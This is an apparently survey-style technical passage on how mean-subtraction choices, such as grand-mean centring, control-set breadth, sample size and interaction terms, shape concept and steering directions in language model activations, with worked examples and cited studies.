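Many studies compute directions for several related concepts, such as emotions or writing styles. In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) take the mean activation over sentences in one style and subtract the mean over sentences in all the other styles. This avoids computing a separate vector for every ordered pair of styles, which would mean 30 vectors for six emotions. Hollowell instead subtracts the grand mean over all the emotions, including the target.

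The two methods give the same direction. Suppose there are K classes, and the grand mean G is the average of their K class means, which is how *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* defines it. The target class makes up a share 1/K of G, so the result for contaminated control sets applies with p = 1/K:

target mean − G = (1 − 1/K)·(target mean − mean of the other K − 1 classes)

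With six emotions, subtracting the grand mean from one emotion's vector gives a vector five-sixths as long as subtracting the mean of the other five would. With 171 emotions, the two lengths differ by less than 1%.

Konen and colleagues average over all the sentences in the other styles together, so a style with more sentences gets more weight, whereas a grand mean of class means weights every style equally. Because of this difference in weighting, the two methods can give slightly different directions when the styles have different numbers of sentences.

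Subtracting the grand mean removes whatever all the siblings have in common. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* studied 201 mathematical concepts and found that vectors computed against a single baseline set shared a large component, which subtracting the mean over all the concepts removed. Replacing general text with stories in the worked example is the same kind of improvement.

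#### Less of the others

Subtracting the grand mean G also makes the vectors depend on one another. The K class means sum to K·G, so subtracting G from each leaves K centred vectors that sum to zero. Each centred vector is therefore the negative of the sum of the others.

For perpendicular concepts of equal length, it is easy to work out how much this matters. Let the concept directions be w₁, …, w_K, each with length 1, and let each class contain only its own concept plus whatever is common to all classes. The common part cancels, and the vector for the first concept is

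v₁ = (1 − 1/K)·w₁ − (1/K)·(w₂ + … + w_K)

So v₁ contains the wanted concept and a little "less of" each of the others. Its squared length is (1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)/K², which simplifies to (K − 1)/K. The dot product with w₁ is also (K − 1)/K. Dividing this by the length gives

cosine with w₁ = √((K − 1)/K)

| Number of siblings (K) | Cosine with the pure concept |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
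| 171 | 0.997 |

Subtracting the grand mean also subtracts a fraction of every other concept in the set. This impurity is negligible with 171 concepts but noticeable with five, where the vector contains 0.8 of the wanted concept and −0.2 of each of the other four. With only two opposite concepts, such as love and hate, the subtraction gives half the difference between them, so "less hate" is as large a part of the vector as "more love".

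The value of 0.997 applies to perpendicular concepts, but emotions are not perpendicular. The small parts subtracted for each sibling point in different directions if the siblings are unrelated, but add up if the siblings are similar. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that most emotions other than calm are negative, so a vector for calm that subtracts their mean largely captures the general difference between positive and negative feelings, instead of the specific difference between calm and anxious. Adding more negative emotions to the family would not weaken this effect.

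The dependence between the vectors also affects how to interpret the cosines between them. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that if K centred vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs of them is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever the data. The proof expands the squared length of their sum, which is zero:

0 = (sum of the K squared lengths) + (sum of the dot products over all ordered pairs)

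If every vector has length ℓ, the first sum is K·ℓ². The K(K − 1) dot products therefore add up to −K·ℓ², so the average cosine is −1/(K − 1). This is −0.25 for five concepts and about −0.006 for 171. Abrahao earlier treated an average near this value as evidence that language models learn a particular symmetrical arrangement of categories, but later withdrew the claim because centring alone produces such an average.

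Brain researchers ran into the same problem years earlier. Many of them subtract the mean response over all conditions to remove a pattern that the conditions share. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, simulated responses to faces and houses that had a correlation of 0.3. After the subtraction the correlation was −1, as it always is with two conditions. They warn that some researchers had interpreted such negative correlations as opposing patterns of brain activity.

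Their simulation also shows that subtraction can make a weak response look reliable. In two separate sets of data, the response to faces was fairly consistent (a correlation of 0.7 between the sets), while the response to houses was consistent only because of the shared pattern (0.3). After subtraction, houses were exactly as consistent as faces, because the vector for houses had become "less faces". Similarly, a concept that a model barely represents can still get a reproducible direction from its siblings, and this risk is greatest in small families.

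Garrido and colleagues recommend skipping the subtraction in most cases. That advice suits their correlations better than it suits concept directions, because a concept direction computed without the subtraction would keep the offset and everything the siblings share.

### How many examples it takes

Sampling noise is the last term in the formula for the difference, and more examples reduce it. Let σ₁² be the variance of the activations in the target set, added up over all dimensions, and σ₂² the same for the control set. With n₁ independent texts in one set and n₂ in the other, the expected squared length of the noise is

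σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂

Here n counts texts, not tokens, because tokens in the same story are far from independent. A larger control set reduces the noise without any new target examples. If both sets vary equally and the control set is ten times as large as the target set, the noise variance is 1.1·σ²/n₁, compared with 2·σ²/n₁ for sets of equal size.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two independent noise vectors are usually almost perpendicular to each other and to the noise-free difference. If L is the length of that noise-free difference, two vectors computed from separate samples should therefore agree at roughly

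cosine ≈ L² / (L² + σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂)

Scherbakov and colleagues measured this agreement in three models. With 8 stories on each side, two independently extracted vectors had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. With 128 stories, it was 0.91 to 0.93. For n stories on each side, the formula becomes 1/(1 + R/n), where R is the total variance of single stories divided by L². The results for 8 stories imply that R is between about 9 and 12.5. With those values, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, which matches the measurements.

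With 500 stories on each side, the same values of R predict a cosine of about 0.98, but the measured value was 0.994 to 0.995. This is probably because Scherbakov and colleagues kept matched stories together in this comparison but sampled the two sides independently in the smaller ones. Two stories with the same setup, language and genre share many accidental features, which cancel. The results for matched halves imply an R of only 2.5 to 3, so one matched pair of stories seems about as useful as four unmatched pairs.

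A direction can classify texts accurately long before it stabilizes. With 8 stories on each side, a randomly chosen concept story scored higher than a randomly chosen opposite story 81% to 93% of the time. But a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47 between two vectors computed from that many stories means, by the formula, each has a cosine of only about 0.62 to 0.69 with the noise-free difference. Someone who checked only the classification score might stop collecting stories while the direction was still mostly noise.

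Other studies suggest similar sample sizes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and compared vectors from small samples with one from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These cosines are somewhat inflated because the small samples came from those same 500 pairs.

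Noise also makes a vector longer, since the expected squared length of the computed difference is L² plus the noise variance. This may explain why, in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the sample grew, while steering improved. A long difference vector is therefore not good evidence of a strong concept, particularly if it comes from a handful of examples.

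Removing a confound can leave the vector more affected by noise. In the worked example, subtracting the mean of all stories instead of general text reduces the squared length of the difference from 11.8 to 3.6. If the noise per story is the same, the cleaner vector needs more than three times as many stories to be equally reproducible. Most of the other vector's reproducibility came from the story component, which the subtraction was meant to remove. Scherbakov and colleagues found a related pattern across their 1,036 pairs, with the direction settling more slowly when the two sets of stories used more similar words. Truthfulness and lying, for example, were among the slowest 5% in every model.

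Adding more examples does not reduce a difference present in all of them. Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors from two story-writing models, using 500 stories on each side from each writer, and found a median cosine of about 0.87. Mixed samples of the same size gave cosines of 0.994 or higher, so noise cannot account for the gap. A writer's general style should cancel, because the same model wrote both sides. The remaining difference is probably in how the two models write about a concept such as honesty, which more stories from only one of them would not reveal.

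### Prompt text that both sides share

The prompt offers a simple test of cancellation because researchers can make it identical on both sides of the subtraction. Scherbakov and colleagues ran their stories through the models in five formats. In the plainest, the input was only the story. Another added an opening sentence contrasting the concept with its opposite. Others presented the story as a user's message or an assistant's reply. In every format, they averaged activations over the story's tokens only, but those activations can still reflect the text before them.

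If the introductory sentence adds the same vector to the activations for both sides, it should cancel, and it nearly did. Adding the sentence to the plain format gave directions whose average cosine with the originals was 0.972 to 0.983, depending on the model. The largest change came from replacing the plain story in a base model with an assistant's reply in the chat version of that model, where the request described the contrast. The average cosine was then 0.897 to 0.923, and part of that drop may come from the change of model.

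Sampling noise probably does not explain the remaining differences, because the stories were the same in every format. Directions for how a response is written, such as verbosity or mentioning one's training, moved the most, while directions such as comforting versus tormenting hardly moved. Scherbakov and colleagues attribute this to the format changing the register of the whole text, which rotates the directions that encode register. The same words before two stories therefore do not always add exactly the same vector to both, as they would if activations were simple sums.

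## Whether concepts add up inside a model

The cancellation argument assumes that a model represents a sports story as "sports" plus "stories", using the same "sports" vector as for a match report. But the model may represent sports differently in the two kinds of text, since a novelist may describe a football match through a player's thoughts, while a reporter gives the score and the scorers. If so, subtracting the mean over all stories leaves a vector for sports as they appear in stories, which may work less well on other kinds of text.

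### The interaction term

Checking this takes four sets of texts: sports stories, sports news reports, romance stories and romance news reports. The table gives made-up mean activations with three components, in the order sport, story and physical struggle. It leaves out the common offset and, to keep the numbers simple, gives romance no component of its own.

| | Story | News report |
|---|---|---|
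| Sports | (2, 3, 1.5) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Romance | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Subtracting romance from sports gives (2, 0, 1.5) for stories and (2, 0, 0) for news reports. The difference between these two results is the interaction term:

interaction = (sports story − romance story) − (sports news − romance news) = (0, 0, 1.5)

If concepts added up, this term would be zero for any sports and stories vectors. Here the two sports directions have a cosine of 2/2.5 = 0.8. Steering a news report with the direction from stories adds 1.5 units of physical struggle for every 2 units of sport. Subtracting the mean of romance stories doesn't remove the struggle, because romance stories contain none in this example.

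An interaction can also be harmless. Suppose the model represented "sports" with a strength of 2 in stories and 1 in news reports, with no struggle component. The interaction would be (1, 0, 0), but both columns would give the same direction. If a researcher rescales the vector, only the part of the interaction that doesn't lie along the "sports" direction matters.

The source of an interaction cannot be identified from the four means alone. Sports stories may describe more physical struggle than match reports do, which would be a difference in content. Or the model may represent the same content differently in different formats. The interaction could also come from romance, because an extra component in romance stories would enter the same formula with a minus sign. With many genres in the control set, the result depends less on any one of them.

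Small interactions are also hard to measure because the formula combines four means instead of two. If the sets have equal size and spread, the result has twice the noise variance of a single difference.

If a direction has to work in both formats, a reasonable choice is the average of the two differences, which statisticians call the main effect. In this example, the average is (2, 0, 0.75). Its cosine is 0.96 with the direction from stories and 0.94 with the direction from news reports.

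### Pure insertion in brain imaging

Brain researchers have made the same assumption. In cognitive subtraction, they measure brain activity during two tasks that differ in one mental component and attribute the difference in activity to that component. To isolate the retrieval of names, they might subtract activity while people look at objects from activity while people name them. The method assumes pure insertion, which means that adding a component to a task leaves the others unchanged.

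In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), Karl Friston and colleagues argued that the brain does not work this way. They recommended factorial designs, which test every combination of the components, as the table above does for topic and format. In an experiment on naming, for example, people might view objects, view colours, name objects and name colours. Researchers can then measure each component by its main effect and report the interaction separately.

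Their own experiment found a large interaction. Part of the temporal lobe responded when people recognised objects, and retrieving the object's name strongly changed that response. Retrieving a name did not activate this region by itself, so a study that looked only for such activation would have missed the region's role. Physical struggle is similar in the example above, since neither sports news nor romance stories contain it.

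This is a warning about subtraction in general, not evidence about language models. A transformer builds its residual stream by adding up the outputs of its layers. Each layer computes its output nonlinearly, so the residual stream is not guaranteed to also be a sum of concepts.

### Narrow concepts and their parents

Sports stories are a special case of stories, just as mammals are a special case of animals. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied how models represent a narrow concept (the child) and the broader concept that contains it (the parent). They start from what an ideal "animal" vector should do. Adding it should make the model more likely to write about an animal, without changing the odds between a mammal and a bird. They prove that if such vectors exist, the difference between child and parent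 is perpendicular to the parent:

parent · (child − parent) = 0

This property is called hierarchical orthogonality. Where it holds, it makes no difference whether we subtract the parent or project it out. To see why, let c be the child's vector and p the parent's. Projecting p out of c gives

c − r·p, where r = (c·p)/(p·p)

Hierarchical orthogonality means that c·p = p·p, so r = 1 and the result is c − p. If r is below 1, the child contains less than one copy of the parent, and subtracting the parent leaves a negative amount of it. If r is above 1, some of the parent remains.

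The earlier worked example comes close to this. With components for sports, stories and male characters, and measured from the mean of general text, the vector for sports stories is (1.96, 2.7, 0.8) and the vector for all stories is (0.16, 2.7, 0.2). This gives r ≈ 1.06. Projecting out the "all stories" vector leaves (1.79, −0.15, 0.59), while subtracting it leaves (1.8, 0, 0.6). The two results differ slightly because the average story contains a little sport and some male characters.

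However, Park and colleagues' result concerns the output embeddings, which have one fixed vector per token, rather than plain averages of activations. They centre these vectors and whiten them, stretching and squeezing the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction. They then estimate a vector for each category with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which favours directions along which the category's words all score about the same. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Researchers usually take steering directions from a model's internal layers, but this transformation works only for the final layer. Park and colleagues describe the geometry of the internal layers as an important open question.

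The result holds up fairly well in its own setting. Park and colleagues tested 593 noun categories in Gemma 2B and found cosines close to 0 between parent vectors and child-minus-parent differences. When they added the difference between "animal" and "plant" to the model's final activations, the gap between the scores of animal words and plant words shifted by 5.1 on average, while the gap between reptile words and mammal words shifted by only −0.06. The second figure is an average over many word pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the gap did change for individual pairs.

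#### Perpendicular by arithmetic

The same pattern can appear in categories whose words share no meaning. Suppose six words have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the first three (a, b and c) form an arbitrary category. The category's mean is p = (a + b + c)/3. Then p·a = p·p = 1/3, so a − p is perpendicular to p.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of Park and colleagues' paper, gives a similar example but uses the sum of the three vectors, for which the child-parent result fails. It also shows plots much like theirs for categories of random objects, for joy and sadness, and for untrained output embeddings. It attributes the similarity to whitening and to random vectors being almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

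Near-perpendicular random vectors cannot fully explain this. If a child and its parent were perpendicular and equally long, their difference would have a cosine of −0.71 with the parent, not 0. In the six-word example, the cosine is 0 because a is one of the words averaged in p. This is set inclusion, meaning that every word in the child category is also in the parent category.

Park and colleagues ran controls that support this explanation. The cosines were far from 0 when they replaced each parent with a random category, but stayed near 0 when they shuffled the word vectors, which destroys their meaning but keeps the categories nested. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a parent's sample no longer contained all of its child's words. The cosines were then around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 for the real ones. Meaning therefore does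 contribute, but the first result alone could not have shown this.

Likewise, if a control set of stories contains the sports stories from the target set, the overlap may partly explain why the difference is perpendicular.

### Tests beyond the output embeddings

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* represents each concept by the mean of its examples' hidden states, which is closer to the averaging method. The pattern described earlier, with a child-parent cosine of about 0.72 and a difference nearly perpendicular to the parent, holds at every layer. This would make r about 1 on average. The study covers 44 vision and language models, so the pattern is not specific to one network.

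Still, this result is weaker evidence for additivity than it first appears. The paper whitens each model's representations before comparing them, and if the examples of "mammal" include the examples of "dog", that overlap would also contribute to the result. The paper also finds that the differences for two siblings, such as dog minus mammal and cat minus mammal, have an average cosine of about −0.30. Centring alone can produce this. If a parent is the mean of its four children and the four differences from it are equally long, Abrahao's formula gives an average cosine of −1/3.

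*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* offers a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and this tendency falls roughly exponentially with distance. The paper assumes that WordNet distance alone determines how often two words co-occur, then predicts the structure of vectors fitted to those counts. The directions of greatest variation should separate broad branches first, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. The researchers found this order in word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word, and in Gemma 2B's output embeddings.

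In the idealised model, the dot product of two word vectors depends only on the distance between the words. "Bird" and "fish" are equally far from "animal", so they have the same dot product with it, and "bird" minus "fish" is perpendicular to "animal". For subtraction to remove a parent concept, "bird" minus "animal" must also be perpendicular to "animal", which the model does not predict for single words. With the decay rate that the paper fits to organisms, a word and its parent have a cosine of only 0.29, so their difference has a cosine of about −0.60 with the parent.

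Averaging each category over all its words changes the result. In a tree of seven words (one root, two children and four grandchildren), the same decay rate gives r ≈ 0.98 between a child's category and the root's. But the child's words are again a subset of the parent's, and set inclusion alone would give exactly 1. The cause of the pattern doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to subtract a vector, provided the difference is perpendicular in the activations they use.

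#### Mathematical concepts

In mathematics, definitions determine which concepts are special cases of others. For example, every group is a monoid because a group is defined as a monoid in which every element has an inverse. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* applied Park and colleagues' estimator to two language models' activations on short texts about such structures. Hierarchical orthogonality requires a cosine of 0 between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference, but the measured cosine was −0.67 to −0.68. Replacing the parent with an unrelated concept gave nearly the same value, −0.70.

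If two vectors have equal length and cosine ρ, the expected value is −√((1 − ρ)/2). The measurements therefore correspond to a cosine of about 0.08 to 0.10 between child and parent, and about 0.02 between unrelated concepts.

Plain centred means came closer. For a concept and its parent, r was 0.72 to 0.85, so subtracting the parent would leave −0.28 to −0.15 of the parent. For an ancestor two steps away, r was 0.52 to 0.59. But r seems to measure how similar two topics are more than whether one contains the other. At three steps apart, r was 0.42 for a concept and its ancestor, and 0.37 for two structures when neither contained the other.

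The failure for mathematics suggests that hierarchical orthogonality is not a general property of activation means. It does not show that subtracting the mean over all stories from the mean over sports stories would fail, because the set of all stories includes sports stories. The texts about monoids did not include the texts about groups, so set inclusion could not help there.

The same paper also tested additivity more directly. If concepts added up, the step from monoid to group should be the same vector as the step from ring to division ring, because both add inverses. Across 21 pairs of structures, steps that added the same requirement had an average cosine of only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.005 to 0.014 for steps that added different ones. Two equally long steps with a cosine of 0.05 differ by a vector about 1.4 times as long as either step, so the interaction, in the terms used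 above, is larger than the effect. Some of this is noise, since vectors from two halves of a concept's texts agree only at about 0.70, and the difference between two similar vectors is noisier still. But vectors built from simple word counts of the same texts had a higher average cosine, 0.17.

The researchers also could not build a structure's vector from the concepts in its definition. For 14 structures, the best weighted sum of those concepts' vectors explained about 20% of the structure's squared length, while the same number of random concepts explained 12% to 17%.

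The models' activations contain the information missing from the concept vectors, which failed because of how the researchers averaged the activations. A classifier trained on activations at the end of statements such as "x is a group" could distinguish true statements from near misses, even for structures absent from its training data. In the larger model, it scored a true statement above a near miss about 98% of the time.

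Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found a similar gap for places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They averaged the activations for all the children of each parent, such as the countries of a region. In Llama 3.1 8B, these averages identified a child's parent 40% of the time, and steering with them made a chosen new parent more likely than the original in only 16% of cases. Replacing the averages with a linear approximation of the model's computation from child to parent raised these figures to 75% and 56%. Hierarchies can therefore have a linear representation that plain averaging captures poorly.

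### Transfer to new genres and languages

The most relevant measurements for stories come from the Feature Stories dataset, whose genres include news reports, letters, diaries and fables. If "honesty" is the same vector in every genre, a direction computed without news reports should still work on them.

A concept's direction still works on genres, languages and story-writing models it wasn't computed from, at least for classification. Scherbakov and colleagues left out one genre at a time, computed each direction from the other nine, and used it to distinguish concept stories from opposite stories in the omitted genre. In the median case, a randomly chosen concept story scored above a randomly chosen opposite story at least 99.9% of the time. The figure was 99.7% to 99.9% for an omitted language, and 99.3% to 99.8% when one model wrote the stories used to compute the direction and another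 wrote the test stories. With training sets of equal size, a direction computed from the omitted genre or language itself did no better in the median case.

However, the directions were not identical. The table gives the median cosine between a direction computed from one group of stories and a direction computed from all the others. The last row gives the earlier figure for story-writing models.

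| Group left out | Median cosine, by model |
|---|---|
| Language | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Genre | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Story-writing model | 0.87 |

Sampling noise explains only a small part of this. Directions from separate batches of 250 matched pairs, with all genres and languages mixed, agreed at 0.988 to 0.990. With that much noise, a direction from 100 pairs and one from 900 should agree at about 0.98 to 0.99, but the measured agreement for genres was about 0.92.

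The rest is an interaction between concept and genre. If the genre-specific part of a direction is perpendicular to the part that all genres share, a cosine of 0.92 implies that the genre-specific part is about a third as long as the shared part, after allowing for noise. By the same calculation, the language-specific part is about a quarter as long. As in the sports example, these figures could reflect either a difference in how the model represents honesty in a fable or a difference in how the story writer depicts it there.

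Classification can be nearly perfect even with interactions of this size or much larger. In the two-by-two table, the interaction is three-quarters as long as the sports vector. Suppose we use the direction from stories to distinguish sports news from romance news. The average gap between the two is 1.6 along this direction, compared with 2 along the correct one. If individual reports' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, a sports report scores higher than a romance report more than 99.9% of the time along either direction.

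The test would also miss a leftover genre component. Both stories in each comparison belong to the same genre, so a direction that contained some of the "news report" concept would raise both scores by about the same amount and leave their order unchanged. The high accuracy does rule out an interaction strong enough to hide or reverse the typical concept in a new genre. Ruling that out is enough for ranking stories within one genre, but steering adds the whole vector, including the part specific to the genres it came from.

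## How the choice of control set changes the direction

Even if concepts added up perfectly inside a model, a researcher would still have to choose how broad the control set should be. If the target examples are stories about football matches, the control set could be sports stories, all stories or all text. A control set that is too broad has too little in common with the target examples, so subtracting its mean leaves a confound in the direction. If the set is too narrow, its mean contains part of the wanted concept, and the subtraction removes that part as well.

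### Football stories and three control sets

Suppose football stories have three components: what sets football apart from other sports (goalkeepers, penalties, the offside rule), what all sports have in common, and storytelling. As in the earlier worked example, the amounts are made up, the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the table leaves out the common offset.

| | Football only | Sport in general | Story |
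|---|---|---|---|
| Football stories | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sports stories | 0.4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stories of every kind | 0.04 | 0.2 | 3 |
| General text | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

Subtracting each of the last three rows from the first gives three different "football" directions. Which one is best depends on what "football" should mean. In the ordinary sense, football is a sport, so the ideal direction has equal amounts of the first two components. In a narrower sense, the ideal direction has only the first component.

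| Control set | Difference | Cosine with football as a sport | Cosine with football only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports stories | (1.6, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Stories of every kind | (1.96, 1.8, 0) | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| General text | (1.99, 1.96, 2.7) | 0.72 | 0.51 |

For the ordinary sense of football, subtracting the mean of sports stories works about as badly as subtracting the mean of general text. Subtracting the sports mean removes everything that football shares with other sports, while subtracting the general-text mean leaves a story component larger than either of the wanted components.

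The best choice also depends on the intended use. A probe for distinguishing football from tennis should use the first difference, which gives a tennis report a score of 0. Under the second difference, a tennis report with 2 units of general sport would score almost half as high as a football report. For steering, the second difference is probably better, because the output should include opponents, a score and spectators as well as goalkeepers.

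A narrow control set has two other drawbacks. The difference between the means is shorter, so at the same noise per story, the direction from the narrow set needs nearly three times as many stories to be as reproducible as the direction from the broad set. The mix of sports in the control set also matters more. If most of the other sports stories were about rugby, the direction would include a noticeable amount of "less rugby", whereas rugby would have little effect in a control set with stories of every kind.

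### Control sets in use

Published control sets differ mainly in what researchers keep the same on both sides of the subtraction. Two of the examples below come from research on how language models represent themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can report that someone has added a concept direction to their activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates a chatbot's default helpful Assistant character from other characters it can play.

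| Wanted concept | Control set | What cancels |
|---|---|---|
| A style or emotion (Konen and colleagues) | Texts in all the other styles | What the whole dataset shares, such as being Reddit comments |
| A reasoning habit (Venhoff and colleagues) | All the reasoning, including the habit itself | Step-by-step reasoning in general |
| A word (Lindsey) | 100 other words in the same prompt | The prompt and the chat format |
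| The Assistant (Lu and colleagues) | All the characters that the model fully played | Most of the content of the questions |
| An emotion (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Stories about all 171 emotions | Topics, the story form and whatever all the emotions share |

Konen and colleagues point out that subtracting all other styles is practical because it doesn't require knowing the style of the text that the model would otherwise have written. A "joy" direction computed this way should work on both sad and angry text. But what the formula subtracts depends on the dataset. Their Reddit comments fall into six emotions, so the control set for joy contains the five others. Their Yelp reviews are either positive or negative, and their third dataset pairs Shakespeare's lines with modern translations. With only two styles, "all other styles" is just the opposite style, as in love − hate.

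The datasets also differ in how well they balance content. A line of Shakespeare and its translation have the same meaning, so most of the content cancels. Angry and joyful Reddit comments are probably about different subjects, and subtracting the other emotions does not remove that difference.

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, changed the control set by giving the mean of each contrasting style equal weight and adding a class of neutral comments. The weighting matters because the classes are very uneven in size, with 19,440 joyful comments and 17,716 neutral ones but fewer than 900 each for disgust and fear. Pooling all the comments would have made 74% of the control set for sadness joyful or neutral. With equal weights, those two classes make up a third.

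Adding the neutral class also broadens the control set. Suppose every emotional comment contains one unit of "emotional" and neutral comments contain none. The control set for sadness has five emotional classes and one neutral class, so its mean contains 5/6 of a unit, and subtracting it leaves 1/6. Without the neutral class, the subtraction would remove the whole unit. The remainder is unwanted if the direction should represent only what sets sadness apart from other emotions, but it should be kept if the direction should also represent what sadness shares with them.

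Diallo and colleagues collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people, who saw strong effects of steering for disgust and fear but hardly any for surprise. The researchers did not compare control sets, so the ratings cannot show whether either change helped.

#### Which tokens to average

Choosing a control set means choosing token positions as well as texts. For each reasoning habit, Venhoff and colleagues averaged over up to ten tokens of each labelled passage and included the token just before it. If the control mean covers every token, sentence openings are more common in the target set than in the control set, and the "backtracking" direction may partly represent "start of a sentence".

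*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* avoids this problem, at least in its formula, by choosing positions the same way for the backtracking examples and the full set. The resulting direction worked best when computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. Steering with this direction made the model write words such as "wait" much more often than steering with the overall mean, a direction for deduction, or a direction for setting up a problem. Most of its effect therefore can't be explained by the common offset or by a feature shared by all kinds of reasoning step.

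#### Changing one word in a prompt

Lindsey used the most tightly matched control set of the five. Lindsey prompted the model to tell the user about each of 50 target words, such as "dust", "trumpets" and "poetry", and recorded the activation at the last token before the reply. The control mean came from the same prompt with 100 other words, including "desks", "gondolas" and "courage". Only the word differs between prompts, so subtracting the mean should largely remove the effects of the instruction, the chat format and the model's preparation for giving an explanation.

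The direction that remains after subtraction depends on the words in the control set. Here they are all common nouns, so subtracting their mean also removes whatever common nouns share. A direction for "Ireland" computed against the same list would keep "country" and "place name" along with whatever is particular to Ireland. To keep only what is particular to Ireland, one would subtract the mean over other countries instead.

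Lindsey notes that a direction made by subtracting the mean of a broad control set has no obvious meaning when reversed. Reversing love − hate gives hate − love, but reversing "dust" gives less dust and a little more of a hundred unrelated things. When Lindsey added reversed directions at a suitable strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought about as often as with the originals. The words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern. Someone who wants to steer both ways along one direction therefore has a reason to subtract the opposite concept instead.

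Even this control set removes only the average effect of the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used the same method for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B and found that a single axis accounted for 18% of the variance among the directions. This axis nearly matched the difference between concepts that the model often detected and concepts that it rarely detected (cosine 0.97). According to the logit lens, that difference raises "facts" and "knowledge" and lowers "confused" and "ambiguous", which suggests something like confidence. The model may be readier to explain some words than others. Subtracting the mean would remove the average readiness, but the direction for a word that the model is especially ready to explain would still contain the excess.

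#### Other characters

Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from "gamer" to "oracle". They wrote five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) for each role and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They also collected 1,200 answers to these questions from the default Assistant, using four prompts that told the model to behave normally and one run with no system prompt. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation over the default answers minus the mean over all the roles.

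Both sides answer the same questions, so most of the question content should cancel. The balance is not exact, because the researchers kept only answers that another model judged fully in character, and answers to some questions may have passed this filter more often than answers to others.

The filter's definition of a fully role-playing answer also excludes any mention of being an AI, which default answers may include. The control answers all follow an instruction to play someone. The axis therefore combines "Assistant" with "not acting" and perhaps with "says it is an AI". Steering strongly away from the Assistant often produced a mystical, theatrical style, which fits a control set full of bards, ghosts and prophets.

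Not all of this is a fault, because Lu and colleagues wanted to measure how far a model had moved from its default character, and a wide mixture of characters suits that purpose. The axis also has an effect in models without chat training, where it promotes helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches and inhibits spiritual ones, so it must contain more than a tendency to mention being an AI.

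### Crossing emotions with topics

Sofroniew and colleagues balanced their control set by topic. For each of 171 emotions, they used 1,200 stories, with 12 on each of the same 100 topics. Hollowell's replication copied this design. Sofroniew and colleagues also read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the stories conveyed the intended emotion.

The averages include only activations from the 50th token of each story onwards. Skipping the opening probably does more to strengthen the directions than to remove unrelated content from them, because text that does not yet show any emotion would be similar on both sides of the subtraction and mostly cancel.

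Using every topic with every emotion is called crossing. To see why it balances topic, write the mean activation for emotion e and topic t as

m(e, t) = centre + E(e) + T(t) + I(e, t)

Here E is the effect of the emotion, T is the effect of the topic, and I is the interaction between them. Averaging over the 100 topics gives

m(e) = centre + E(e) + (average of T) + (average of I for emotion e)

Each emotion has the same number of stories on each topic, so the average of T is the same for every emotion. The grand mean includes this average, so subtracting the grand mean removes it completely.

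If funerals are one of the 100 topics in a crossed design, they make up 1% of the stories about grief and also 1% of the stories about joy. The funeral component therefore cancels when the mean of all the stories is subtracted, although the model has to write some joyful funeral stories. Stories collected from books would not be balanced in this way. If half the stories about grief took place at funerals, compared with 1% of all the stories, the "grief" direction would keep 0.49 of the funeral component.

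Crossing emotions with topics also weakens interactions between them. If the model represents grief differently in stories about hospitals, that difference has a weight of only 1/100 in the average. If the differences for the 100 topics point in unrelated directions, their average is about a tenth as long as a typical one. But crossing doesn't remove features that accompany an emotion in every topic.

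Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that some dataset confounds probably remain. They found that features unrelated to emotion sometimes affected their measurements, so they also projected out the main directions of variation in neutral text.

All 171 sets of stories in the control set show a character feeling something, so subtracting their mean removes whatever emotional stories have in common. The resulting "angry" direction represents how anger differs from the average emotion. Someone who wants to detect emotional writing of any kind should instead subtract the mean over neutral stories on the same topics, because subtracting the mean over emotional stories would remove the concept they want to detect.

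Balanced stories also do not guarantee a clean measurement on other kinds of text. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their directions on twelve chat messages, including one about a baby's first steps and one about a burglar breaking in, and the "loving" direction was active for all twelve. They consider this consistent with the Assistant's tendency to respond with empathy. The chat format might also contribute, since all twelve messages had it and a control set made only of stories does not control for it.

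### Five constructions for mathematical concepts

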